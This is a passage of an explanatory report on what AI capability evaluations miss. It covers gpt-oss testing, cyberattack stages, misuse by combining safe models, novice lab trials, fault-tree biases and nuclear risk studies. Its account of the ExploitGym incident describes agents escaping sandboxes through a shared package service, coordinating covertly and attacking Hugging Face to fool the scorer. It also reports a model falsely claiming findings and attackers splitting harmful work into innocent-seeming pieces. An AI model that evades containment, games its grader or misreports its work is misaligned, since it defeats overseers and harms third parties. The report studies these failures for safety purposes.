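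Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but wouldn't substantially advance them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group found that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

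The study's omissions bias it in different directions. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the open models used for comparison, so they underestimated what those models could do. This makes the release of gpt-oss look more consequential than it was, so correcting it would if anything strengthen their conclusion. But they also used fairly small training sets and simple scaffolds, and did not try further pre-training on the material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original data. A more thorough attacker might therefore get more from gpt-oss than they did. They did not test AI self-improvement, because they thought the model was far from the High level in that category.

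I would expect the cyber result to be the weaker evidence of inability.

On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints, so the test couldn't distinguish a model that was close to succeeding from one that was far from it. Many failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which a better scaffold might partly fix. But Wallace and colleagues tried several other elicitation methods, and none added more than four points.

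Solving 75% of professional-level hacking exercises would take an estimated 367 attempts per exercise. That might be feasible for a well-resourced group searching open-source code for flaws, but it would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live network.

The comparison with o3 is reassuring only if o3 was comfortably below High. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High biological capability but did not share them, so outsiders can't tell how close o3 was to High.

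METR made 17 recommendations, under guidelines that limited it to changes OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight. METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. The review did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or cases such as a biology start-up heavily retraining the model and publishing the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, though it says its conclusions did not change.

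### Lower bounds and limited claims of inability

Barnett and Thiergart treat evaluation results as lower bounds partly because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's best performance. A model might also learn a missing skill from material it reads during a task. They conclude that failure alone is not strong evidence that a capability is absent.

A failed test can't prove that a capability is absent, but some failures are much stronger evidence than others. If a model has the capability, a few prompts might have a 30% chance of revealing it, while a well-funded team that fine-tunes the model on good examples might have a 90% chance.

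Barnett and Thiergart also accept that evaluators of misuse need to consider only what humans can elicit, not everything the model could ever do. Evaluators whose resources match the attackers' can therefore support a limited claim of inability, for example that a group with a few million dollars and the methods of August 2025 probably couldn't get a particular kind of help from the model. Such a claim could be one step in a safety case.

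Evaluators can strengthen the claim that a capability is absent by modifying the model as well as prompting it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that the success of some attacks on a model's weights or internal activity correlates with the success of held-out prompt attacks. These attacks can therefore give evaluators some warning about prompts they haven't tried.

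The risk also rises with the number of attackers. Suppose there is still a 9% chance that the capability exists after a strong red team fails to find it, and that each attacking group has a 30% chance of finding it if it exists. One group then has about a 2.7% chance of success. With twenty independent groups, the chance that at least one succeeds is almost the full 9%. These figures are probably too high if the attackers would fail for the same reason the red team did, and too low if they have a method the red team lacked.

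Evaluators may have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to versions of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart point out that these advantages disappear if someone steals the weights, and that evaluators can't easily judge what a state could do because much of the relevant information is secret. The gpt-oss weights were public from the start. OpenAI may have had better training methods than most attackers in August 2025, but attackers can keep applying newer methods to the same model. Wallace and colleagues note that a series of open releases could gradually reach High capability even if each one adds only a little.

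Tests that elicit a model's abilities only as well as human attackers could do not address the risk from a misaligned model acting on its own. Such a model might use its abilities better than any evaluator could elicit them. Fine-tuning can't reliably reveal a skill that humans don't know how to demonstrate, such as exploiting a type of software flaw that nobody has discovered. Reinforcement learning can sometimes find strategies that humans wouldn't think of, but evaluators still have to recognize a good result, and the model has to try the strategy at least once.

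## Which pathways to harm have evaluations left out, and what have incidents shown?

Even when evaluators get a model to do its best on every task, they can miss a route to harm that none of the tasks resembles. Common safety tests give one model a single prompt or a self-contained exercise, while threat models usually describe a longer process with several steps, several tools and at least one person who adapts when things go wrong.

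Conversations are the simplest example of an omitted pathway. According to Business Standard, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. In one example, a user who wants help with a romance scam asks questions that each look harmless, gradually presenting the scam as finding a partner for a recently widowed relative. Anthropic recommends simulating the whole conversation, with another model playing the user, and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

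This can change a result a lot. If a model has an independent 2% chance of giving a bad answer at each turn, it has a 33% chance of giving at least one in twenty turns. A user who is steering the conversation would probably have a higher chance of getting one.

Some pathways to harm don't depend on a model's answers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes misaligned systems acting on their own, harmful use by people, organizational failure and competitive deployment. Capability tests mostly address the first two. A company that ignores an alarm, or releases a model early because a rival has, creates a risk that prompting the model can't reveal. The paper is conceptual and gives no estimates, so it offers no reason to think the untested pathways are riskier than the tested ones.

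### The neglected stages of a cyberattack

Security specialists often describe an intrusion as a chain of seven stages. Attackers gather information about a target (reconnaissance), prepare their tools, deliver them, exploit a weakness, install software that maintains their access, set up a channel for controlling the system, and carry out their goal, such as stealing data. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) used this chain to look for gaps in AI testing.

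The Google DeepMind team started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They chose seven common types of attack and looked for the bottlenecks in each, meaning the stages that require the most time, money or skill from attackers. They then selected 50 private hacking exercises to test the skills needed at those stages.

"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" concluded that evaluations had paid a lot of attention to exploiting weaknesses and had often overlooked reconnaissance, evading detection and staying inside a network. This could matter because testing only exploitation can miss what a model does best. In the paper's own test, Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental model at the time, solved 11 of the 50 exercises and did worst on exploitation. Its success rate was 40% on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, 30%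 on writing malicious software, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploitation.

These scores are out of date, and they were never very precise. The fifty exercises were divided among four skills, so each skill had only a few, and the model could issue just 30 commands per exercise. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model may have done better at evasion because those exercises depended less on long sequences of exact syntax. The ranking may therefore partly reflect the format of the exercises.

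An attacker has to get through every stage, so the effect of AI depends on which stage it makes easier. Suppose (with invented figures) that a criminal group has a 50% chance of breaking into a network and a 10% chance of then staying unnoticed, for an overall chance of 5%. An AI model raises the chance of breaking in to 55% and the chance of staying unnoticed to 40%. The overall chance rises to 22%, more than four times as high, but a test of breaking in would show only the rise from 50% to 55%.

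The framework has its own gaps. Its table of techniques lists eight under exploitation and only three under installation. Phishing is the first of the seven attack types, but none of the three kinds of exercise seems to involve deceiving anyone. The 12,000 cases seem to come largely from Google's records of how known hacking groups used Gemini. Those records can't include groups that run other models on their own computers, or uses that Gemini wasn't yet good enough for.

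There is decent evidence that cyber evaluations left out parts of the attack chain, though it comes from a review of the field rather than a count. Nobody has measured how much of the damage from AI-assisted attacks depends on those parts.

### Combining models that are safe alone

Developers usually test one model at a time, but an attacker can use several. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies an attacker with access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that usually complies. The attacker gives the strong model the difficult but harmless part of a job and the weak model the easy but harmful part.

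The first experiment tested whether models could be used to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. It used 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each. The strong models were three versions of Claude 3, which nearly always refused when asked directly. The table shows the results with the most capable version, Claude 3 Opus, which scored zero by itself.

| Weaker model | Best score by itself | Score combined with Claude 3 Opus |
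|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

Llama 2 70B had the largest and best-known gain, with its score rising from 3% to 43%. Mixtral gained only 6 points from working with Opus and did slightly worse with the smallest Claude model than on its own.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether dividing the job was enough by having the same model do both parts, and Llama 2 70B still reached only 3%. This is the kind of ablation that the two-part standard requires, and it shows that nearly all of the score for that pair of models came from combining them. Adding up the two models' risks as if they were separate, independent pathways, with success rates of 3% and zero, would have predicted a total of only 3%.

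The experiment is weaker as evidence about harm. GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw, and Claude had written the questions. Jones and colleagues argue that such a large jump would still appear with better grading, which seems likely. More seriously, they compared the combination only with other uses of AI. A competent programmer, or someone who copied an ordinary program from the internet, might not need the strong model. Jones and colleagues deliberately studied attackers without that option, either because the attackers want to automate the work or because the task is beyond human ability.

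If they are right, though, a refusal rate is a poor measure of the risk from this pathway, because the strong model never receives a harmful request. Testing combinations before release is also an incomplete solution. Three strong models and five weak ones already made 15 pairs to test, and a developer can't test its model with one that another company will release next year. Jones and colleagues recommend continuing to test for as long as a model is in use.

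### Novices in a real laboratory

The cyber tests mostly left out things that could make an attack easier, so they may understate the risk. Biology tests done on a computer can overstate it, because they leave out the laboratory work.

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with help from either AI models or the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of the AI group (four of 77 people) and 6.6% of the internet group (five of 76) completed the core sequence of tasks.

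The trial found no evidence that AI helped novices finish, but it was too small to rule out a fairly large effect. Only nine participants finished, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about four-fifths or nearly tripling it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant.

Novices gained far more from AI when they worked only on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using the models' full abilities.

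The missing physical step explains part of the contrast. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of having a sound plan from 20% to 80%, and a novice with a sound plan has a 7% chance of carrying it out at the bench. An evaluator who tested only the planning would report 80%, but the AI-assisted novice's chance of success would be 5.6%.

But the difficulty of the bench work doesn't explain why the advantage of having AI disappeared. In this example, AI still quadruples the chance of success, from 1.4% to 5.6%, because the bench work lowers both groups' chances by the same proportion. Perhaps the few people who were good at bench work could also find what they needed online. Or perhaps AI advice helps less with a failing experiment than with a written question. It's also possible that AI did help, but the trial was too small to show it.

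The trial is the better guide to what novices could do in 2025, because it included a step that computer-based tests leave out. It is a much weaker guide to what people with laboratory training could do, because they don't face the same bottleneck. For them, the computer-based results may be more accurate. The models are also more than a year old, and a newer one might be better at diagnosing what went wrong in an experiment, which is where novices most need help.

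### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, models that work on a task in a loop with tools. Each was supposed to work alone inside a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. In its technical report, OpenAI adds that they downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level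 control of a computing cluster.

The sandboxes looked separate but shared a service for installing software packages, which OpenAI had provided so that agents would not need direct internet access. As METR understands it, the service's makers had not specifically designed it to hide users' activity from one another. Agents noticed traces of other agents and began leaving messages. The service also had its own internet connection, and agents found ways to reach the internet through it.

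OpenAI had assumed that the agents could not interact, and both the test's design and its security depended on that assumption. ExploitGym scores each agent on its own task, so it measures what one agent can do. A group that pools its discoveries can be far more capable. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries, and each agent has a 5% chance of making each one. If 50 agents work separately, the chance that at least one makes all three is about 0.6%. If they share what they find, the chance that the group makes all three is about 79%. The difference would be smaller if copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places, but a test of single agents would not detect it.

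OpenAI also had not intended to set impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. METR cites ExploitGym's own estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some had budgets that let them continue for days. Large budgets measure capability better, but here they also gave the agents more time to find a way out.

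METR and OpenAI differ somewhat on the agents' motives. OpenAI describes the search for solutions online as a primary driver. METR thinks the agents attacked mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR had an AI system classify the main motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified about 60 as trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as looking for solutions or other agents' records. METR admits that the two motives are often hard to tell apart.

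The effort was pointless in any case, because agents had worked out early on how to produce correct answers and could have passed by submitting them. They assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, but OpenAI's version didn't check this.

The first claim is well supported under the two-part standard. OpenAI says that these agents were supposed to work independently, and the test did not account for them pooling their work. But some staff already knew of the pathway. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service in this way, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The service failed under the load on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The failure was organizational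 as well as technical, because the leaders responsible for the response had not understood the significance of the messages.

The second claim, that communication produced most of the outcome, is plausible but unproven. METR thinks the agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a long run. Some of its evidence is quite direct. One agent's discovery soon appeared in the work of hundreds of others, and some agents gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the group. But METR also says it is difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Single agents also achieved a good deal. OpenAI reports that two of them independently broke through the same sandbox layer on 9 July, and that the second then reached the internet.

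A rerun with the message board blocked would help settle this, but OpenAI has restricted access to the model used for about 95% of the agents, and METR could not query it. METR also had too much material to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, to analyze the transcripts, and it found errors in Sol's work.

OpenAI did test the effect of a different omission. It ran the agents without the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure their full capability. When OpenAI later measured how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, it found that the standard ChatGPT software and instructions "could" reduce this more than a hundredfold. Given the word "could", this was probably the best case, and OpenAI gives no underlying rates. Still, the missing safeguards seem to have mattered a great deal, so these agents' behavior in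 July is a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would do the same.

In this case the evaluation itself was the pathway to harm, and some of the features that made it a good test of capability also made it dangerous.

### Tests connected to the real internet

According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing before release. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Claude models had breached three organizations during evaluations that Anthropic said were misconfigured.

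AISI has also reported unsanctioned behavior by agents during cyber test runs with live internet access. METR notes that agents from companies other than OpenAI have set up improvised message boards in other incidents, so the behavior isn't limited to OpenAI's models or its package service.

A live internet connection makes a test more realistic, since a real attacker would have one, but it also lets an agent reach systems that the evaluators didn't choose as targets. A simulated network contains only the machines its designers put there, so an agent can't attack outside systems, and the test can't show whether it would if it could. To measure how much the connection contributes to incidents, evaluators would need to compare runs with and without it. They would also need to know how many runs had no incident, a number that incident reports often leave out.

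Such a count would also help with the Hugging Face case. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched used the message board. That is a small minority, but agents couldn't join a board they had not found. Of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Neither proportion gives the probability that another evaluation, with different tasks and a better sandbox, would end in an attack.

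### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. The group tried to break into about thirty organizations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

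This setup differed greatly from OpenAI's. The group used a publicly available model with its safeguards in place, running as a coding agent with access to ordinary security tools. Human operators chose the targets, split the work into harmless-looking pieces, and misrepresented its purpose. A test that scores each request separately could therefore have missed what they were doing. Jones and colleagues had studied a similar division of labor between two models, but here the operators used one model and kept the overall plan to themselves.

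Evaluators arguably did not omit this pathway, since hacking by states was already a standard part of threat models and developers were testing models on cyber tasks well before 2025. At worst, they tested it weakly, by having models do exercises alone when the real danger was a model working with a skilled team.

The 80% to 90% figure measures how the group divided the work, not what AI added to the outcome, so it doesn't answer the second question. A capable espionage group could presumably have broken into some of these organizations without AI, perhaps more slowly or with more people. Measuring the uplift would require knowing how many it would have breached in the same period without Claude. The human decisions may also have been indispensable. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have found things it had not, so the operators had to check its work.

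The case fits what Rodriguez and colleagues had concluded earlier that year, that AI mainly increased the speed and scale of attacks and did not give attackers fundamentally new abilities. But outsiders can't easily check whether it does. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces needed to confirm its account.

Anthropic could detect the campaign because the group was using Anthropic's service, but it could not have seen a group that ran an open-weight model on its own computers. OpenAI likewise investigated its agents only after they triggered an alarm, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Reported incidents therefore come disproportionately from pathways that someone was watching or that ended in a visible breach. Many reported incidents along one pathway may mean that it carries most of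 the risk, or only that it is the easiest to detect.

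## Why do people overlook what is missing from a list?

When people judge a list of possible causes, they tend to underestimate those it leaves out. Psychologists showed this in the 1970s with a question about cars, and later experiments suggest that people rely too much on what comes to mind. Knowing the subject reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Many gaps in AI testing have simpler explanations, though, such as a lack of money or access.

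### The car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that begins with a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to work out how a complicated system might fail and how likely that is. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge a fault tree when its structure changes, using the example of a car that fails to start.

The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh branch covered "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 delays each branch caused. Some saw the full tree, and others saw a pruned tree that left out three of the named branches. Both groups read in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

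Students who noticed that branches were missing from their tree would have moved those branches' share of failures to "all other problems". Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief combined, and 7.8% to other problems. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 47% under "other", but they put 14% there. The table gives the figures for all three groups that saw pruned trees, from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

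| Group that saw a pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" in the full tree | What "other" should have been | What the group gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Students gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. In the first group, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. The second group did not see the branches that other students blamed for more than half of all failures, yet they thought the remaining branches covered 77% of failures. In a further study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures less likely overall.

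The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople, but they did a little better. They should have moved all of the missing share to "other", and they moved about 41%, compared with 16% for students whose tree omitted the same branches. The difference could be partly chance, because this group had only 16 mechanics and the group that saw the full tree had 13.

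The target figures come from other people's judgements, not from repair records. If people spread their estimates fairly evenly over the branches they see, the full tree may have inflated some minor causes, and 47% would be too high. But the groups were judging the same cars, so their answers can't both be right, and only the diagram differed.

### Why the missing causes don't come to mind

The usual explanation is availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This often works because common things are usually easier to remember, but it fails when something else makes an example memorable. In one study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged homicide to be about as frequent a cause of death as stroke, although stroke killed about 11 times as many people. On a fault tree, the words "ignition system" remind people of ignition faults,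 but "all other problems" doesn't bring any particular fault to mind.

If that is the reason, getting people to think of more causes should help. In 1988 Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo reported an experiment in which the error shrank when managers generated more causes of their own.

There are at least two other possible explanations. People may be unsure where a cause belongs. When the starting-system branch is missing, a driver who thinks of a loose cable might count it under "battery", which raises his estimate for that branch even though he has remembered the fault. People may also assume that whoever drew the tree included all the important causes, in which case it would be fairly reasonable to leave little for "other".

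Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and sensible trust in the diagram. They varied how credible the cover story was, and they observed separately how participants generated causes and how they sorted them into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made it worse where the categories were unclear. Participants had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree should contain, but Russo and Kolzow could trace none of the error to those expectations.

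A later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), complicates the advice to think of more causes. It found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, although they still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches. But in a second experiment, people who generated more causes gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who generated fewer. Coming up with many causes felt difficult, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few other causes existed.

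This looks like the opposite of the 1988 result, but two further experiments in the 2000 paper suggest how both could be true. People who knew little about a subject judged by how easy it felt to recall causes, while people who knew more judged by the causes they recalled. Dubé-Rioux and Russo's managers may have known enough for the longer list to help them. If so, asking people to think harder could backfire when they don't know the field, which is a reason to give them a structured way to search for causes.

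### From car trouble to AI evaluations

These experiments tested students, mechanics and managers, so applying them to AI evaluators requires an argument.

A developer's risk report may have a similar form, with several named pathways to harm and a short final section for the rest, as Anthropic's did in February 2026. The reader then has to judge how much risk belongs in that final section. Evaluators know far more about AI than the students knew about cars, but the mechanics were experts too. An evaluator can also be an expert in one part of a threat model and a layperson in another. A machine-learning engineer who reads a list of routes to a biological weapon, for example, may be about as likely to overlook a missing one as the students were with cars.

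Other technical experts have made similar mistakes. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. The designers had treated the systems as independent, much as OpenAI, before the attack on Hugging Face, assumed that its agents could not interact. Slovic and colleagues also describe a test in which seven well-known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the correct height, but none of the ranges contained it.

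Availability could also make the uneven record of AI incidents more misleading, because evaluators will most easily remember the pathways that produced reported incidents. The geographer Robert Kates found that people living on flood plains similarly tended to treat recent floods as an upper limit on what could happen.

The effect may be smaller in AI evaluations, because the participants were judging a diagram they had been given, while evaluators often spend weeks on a threat model, argue about it with colleagues and sometimes send it to outside reviewers. People can also make the opposite error and give a hazard too much weight. Slovic and colleagues point out that discussing an unlikely hazard makes it easier to imagine, and so can make it seem more likely regardless of the evidence. A frightening, well-known AI scenario may therefore get too much attention.

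An error as large as the students' would roughly halve the estimate of total risk. Suppose evaluators put the risk from the pathways they tested at 5% and, like the second group of students, believe that their list covers 77% of the total. They would estimate the total at about 6.5%. If the list really covered only 39%, the total would be about 12.8%. There is no good reason to expect AI evaluators to make an error of exactly this size, but they seem likely to err in the same direction.

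### Old models and missing settings

Readers can also miss something that the researchers knew but didn't mention. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) looked for such omissions in published research on how well language models perform in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They identified 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026, and could read the full text of 4,766.

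For each paper, the audit compared the strongest model tested with the strongest model publicly available at the time of the test. It measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score and sets GPT-5 at 150. Among the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median gap was 10.45 points (10.85 in an earlier version of the audit). For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 leads the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only about three-quarters as much. The median gap grew by about 4 points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, the most common main model was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

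Many papers also left out how they had run the test. These are the shares of full-text papers that reported each detail, counting only papers to which it applied:

| Detail | Papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.2% |

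Without an evaluation's settings, a reader can't tell whether a poor result comes from a weak model or a weak test. Abstracts often make this worse by overgeneralizing. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state a conclusion about AI in general when the paper tested particular models in a particular setup.

### How far to trust the audit

The reporting figures are more reliable than the median gap of 10.45 points, because the size of the gap depends heavily on when each test took place. For the majority of papers, which don't give a test date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or when the model came out if that was later. Assuming no delay between testing and publication raised the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year's delay lowered it to 3.83.

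They could avoid the guess for 746 papers that gave a usable date, and the median gap for those papers was only 3.52 points. Those papers aren't a random sample, since 28% of medical papers gave a date and only 5% of coding papers did. But 3.52 is close to the figure for a one-year delay, so the typical delay may be nearer to a year than to six months. If so, much of the headline gap would have opened up after the researchers finished testing. A reader in 2026 would still be reading about an old model, but it would be less fair to say that the researchers chose one.

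Unclear model names add to the uncertainty. Gringras and Salahshoor counted a bare mention of "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and when they used a rule based on dates instead, the median fell to 9.01. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, did most of the reading, though they checked its work against 231 papers coded by people. They estimate that their search found about 60% of the relevant papers in the two topic areas they tested.

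None of this shows that a newer model or a better setup would have reversed a paper's conclusion. Gringras and Salahshoor say so, and they didn't rerun any of the tests. A missing detail also doesn't mean the researchers neglected it. They may, for example, have turned on the reasoning mode and not thought to mention it.

The audit covers applied research, not dangerous-capability evaluations. AI developers usually test their newest models before release, so the age of the model should be much less of a problem in those evaluations. Unreported settings could be a problem in both, but the audit can't show how common they are in dangerous-capability evaluations.

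### Oversight or constraint?

A researcher who tests a cheap model because she can't afford the best one has left the best one out knowingly. Gringras and Salahshoor note that running a frontier reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as running a smaller or non-reasoning model from the same company. Publication is also slow, and many reporting rules are older than reasoning modes. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't estimate how much each of these factors contributes to the omissions.

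In 4,014 of the papers, a stronger model from the same family appears to have been available when the researchers ran their test. Cost or limited access could explain the use of a weaker model just as well as carelessness could.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities work under similar limits. Very long cyber runs are expensive, and METR had to limit its advice on gpt-oss to changes OpenAI could make quickly. Evaluators also lack much information about attackers because it is secret. Secrecy also limits what outsiders know about evaluations, because a developer may have good reason not to publish a pathway that would help someone cause harm.

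The best evidence of whether evaluators overlooked a pathway or couldn't test it is what they wrote before the test. If their plan lists the pathway and explains why they couldn't test it, they didn't overlook it. If the plan doesn't mention the pathway, they probably didn't think of it. A published report is weaker evidence, because the developer may have removed the pathway from it for security reasons.

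Some failures fit neither description. Some of OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' messages before the Hugging Face attack, but its leaders missed their significance. A more complete list or a larger testing budget wouldn't necessarily have helped.

If evaluators drop a pathway because it is too expensive to test and don't say so, later readers may overlook it. The fault-tree experiments suggest that readers of a pruned list will underestimate how much is missing, and that a general warning about "other" risks won't do much to correct them. Naming the untested pathway should help more, and it takes very little space. Gringras and Salahshoor make a similar point about test settings. Stating the exact model, the level of capability the paper claims to measure and whether reasoning was on would take about two sentences in most papers.

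## Which methods find missing pathways?

Evaluators can name an untested pathway only if somebody has thought of it. Engineers in the nuclear and chemical industries use procedures in which a team asks the same questions about every part of a system, and AI researchers have started to borrow them. AI evaluators have also developed their own methods, most of which vary the test setup or bring in different testers.

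### Fault trees and event trees

Analysts build an event tree forwards from an initial failure, such as a leaking pipe. They consider whether each safety system in turn works or fails, until every branch ends in safety or an accident. They build a fault tree, like the one for the car that won't start, backwards from an unwanted event, such as the loss of emergency cooling, to its causes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor pipe leaks once in 1,000 years and the core melts if emergency cooling then fails. The cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and they share one power supply. Each pump independently fails 5% of the time, so both fail together 0.25% of the time. The power supply fails 0.8% of the time. The cooling system therefore fails about 1% of the time, so a leak melts the core about once in 100,000 years.

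A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of failures that defeats the system. The pair of pumps is one, and the power supply is another. *Fault trees for decision making in systems analysis*, a thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a computer program that ranks cut sets by importance. Here it would rank the power supply first, which accounts for about three-quarters of the failures.

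Such a ranking can expose a dominant pathway that designers thought was minor, but only if the pathway is in the tree. An analyst who forgot that the pumps share a power supply would put the chance of failure at 0.25%, about a quarter of the correct figure. Shared causes are easy to forget, and the designers of Browns Ferry forgot one involving their cables. The method also can't identify an initial failure that nobody listed.

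### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) applied both kinds of tree to nuclear power plants. The study took three years, 70 person-years and about $4 million. American plants of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, but that record alone could rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above one melted core per 67 reactor-years. The study's analysts screened thousands of accident sequences and estimated a rate of one melted core per 20,000 reactor-years.

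Regulators had concentrated on a sudden break in a large pipe. The study gave more weight to small leaks and to transients, which are events, such as a loss of outside power, that require the reactor to shut down. Both happen more often than a large break, and either can lead to a core melt if cooling fails afterwards.

The analysts admitted that they couldn't prove their list was complete. They thought a serious omission unlikely, partly because a large release of radioactivity requires melted fuel and they understood the physical ways in which fuel can melt. This reasoning limits what a list can miss, because even an accident that nobody imagined would have to melt fuel to cause a large release. AI evaluators can use the same approach for some harms. Making a biological weapon requires laboratory work, for example, but no comparable step is common to every harmful use of AI.

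According to a later history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's methods in general but called some calculations "indefensible" and criticized the "soothing tones" of a summary that ignored the uncertainty in the estimates. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* lists unsound comparisons with other risks, incomplete data and limited peer review among the study's other faults. One comparison in the summary equated the chance of a reactor accident killing 1,000 people with the chance of a meteor doing so. The study also left out sabotage, which is a large omission for anyone who wants to apply its methods to deliberate misuse.

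In early 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the review's findings and told its staff to use such methods with caution. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, attributes the gradual loss of cooling water to equipment failure and to operators who didn't understand the reactor's condition. The accident restored the study's reputation because, as the Commission points out, the study had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to a meltdown.

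The accident supports the study's ranking of pathways much more than its probabilities. The study estimated one melted core per 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the fewer than 100 reactors then running had less than a 2% chance of a meltdown in the three and a half years after publication. One accident is weak evidence, but it suggests that the estimate was too low. A list of pathways can apparently be useful even when its probability estimates are poor.

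### Guide words

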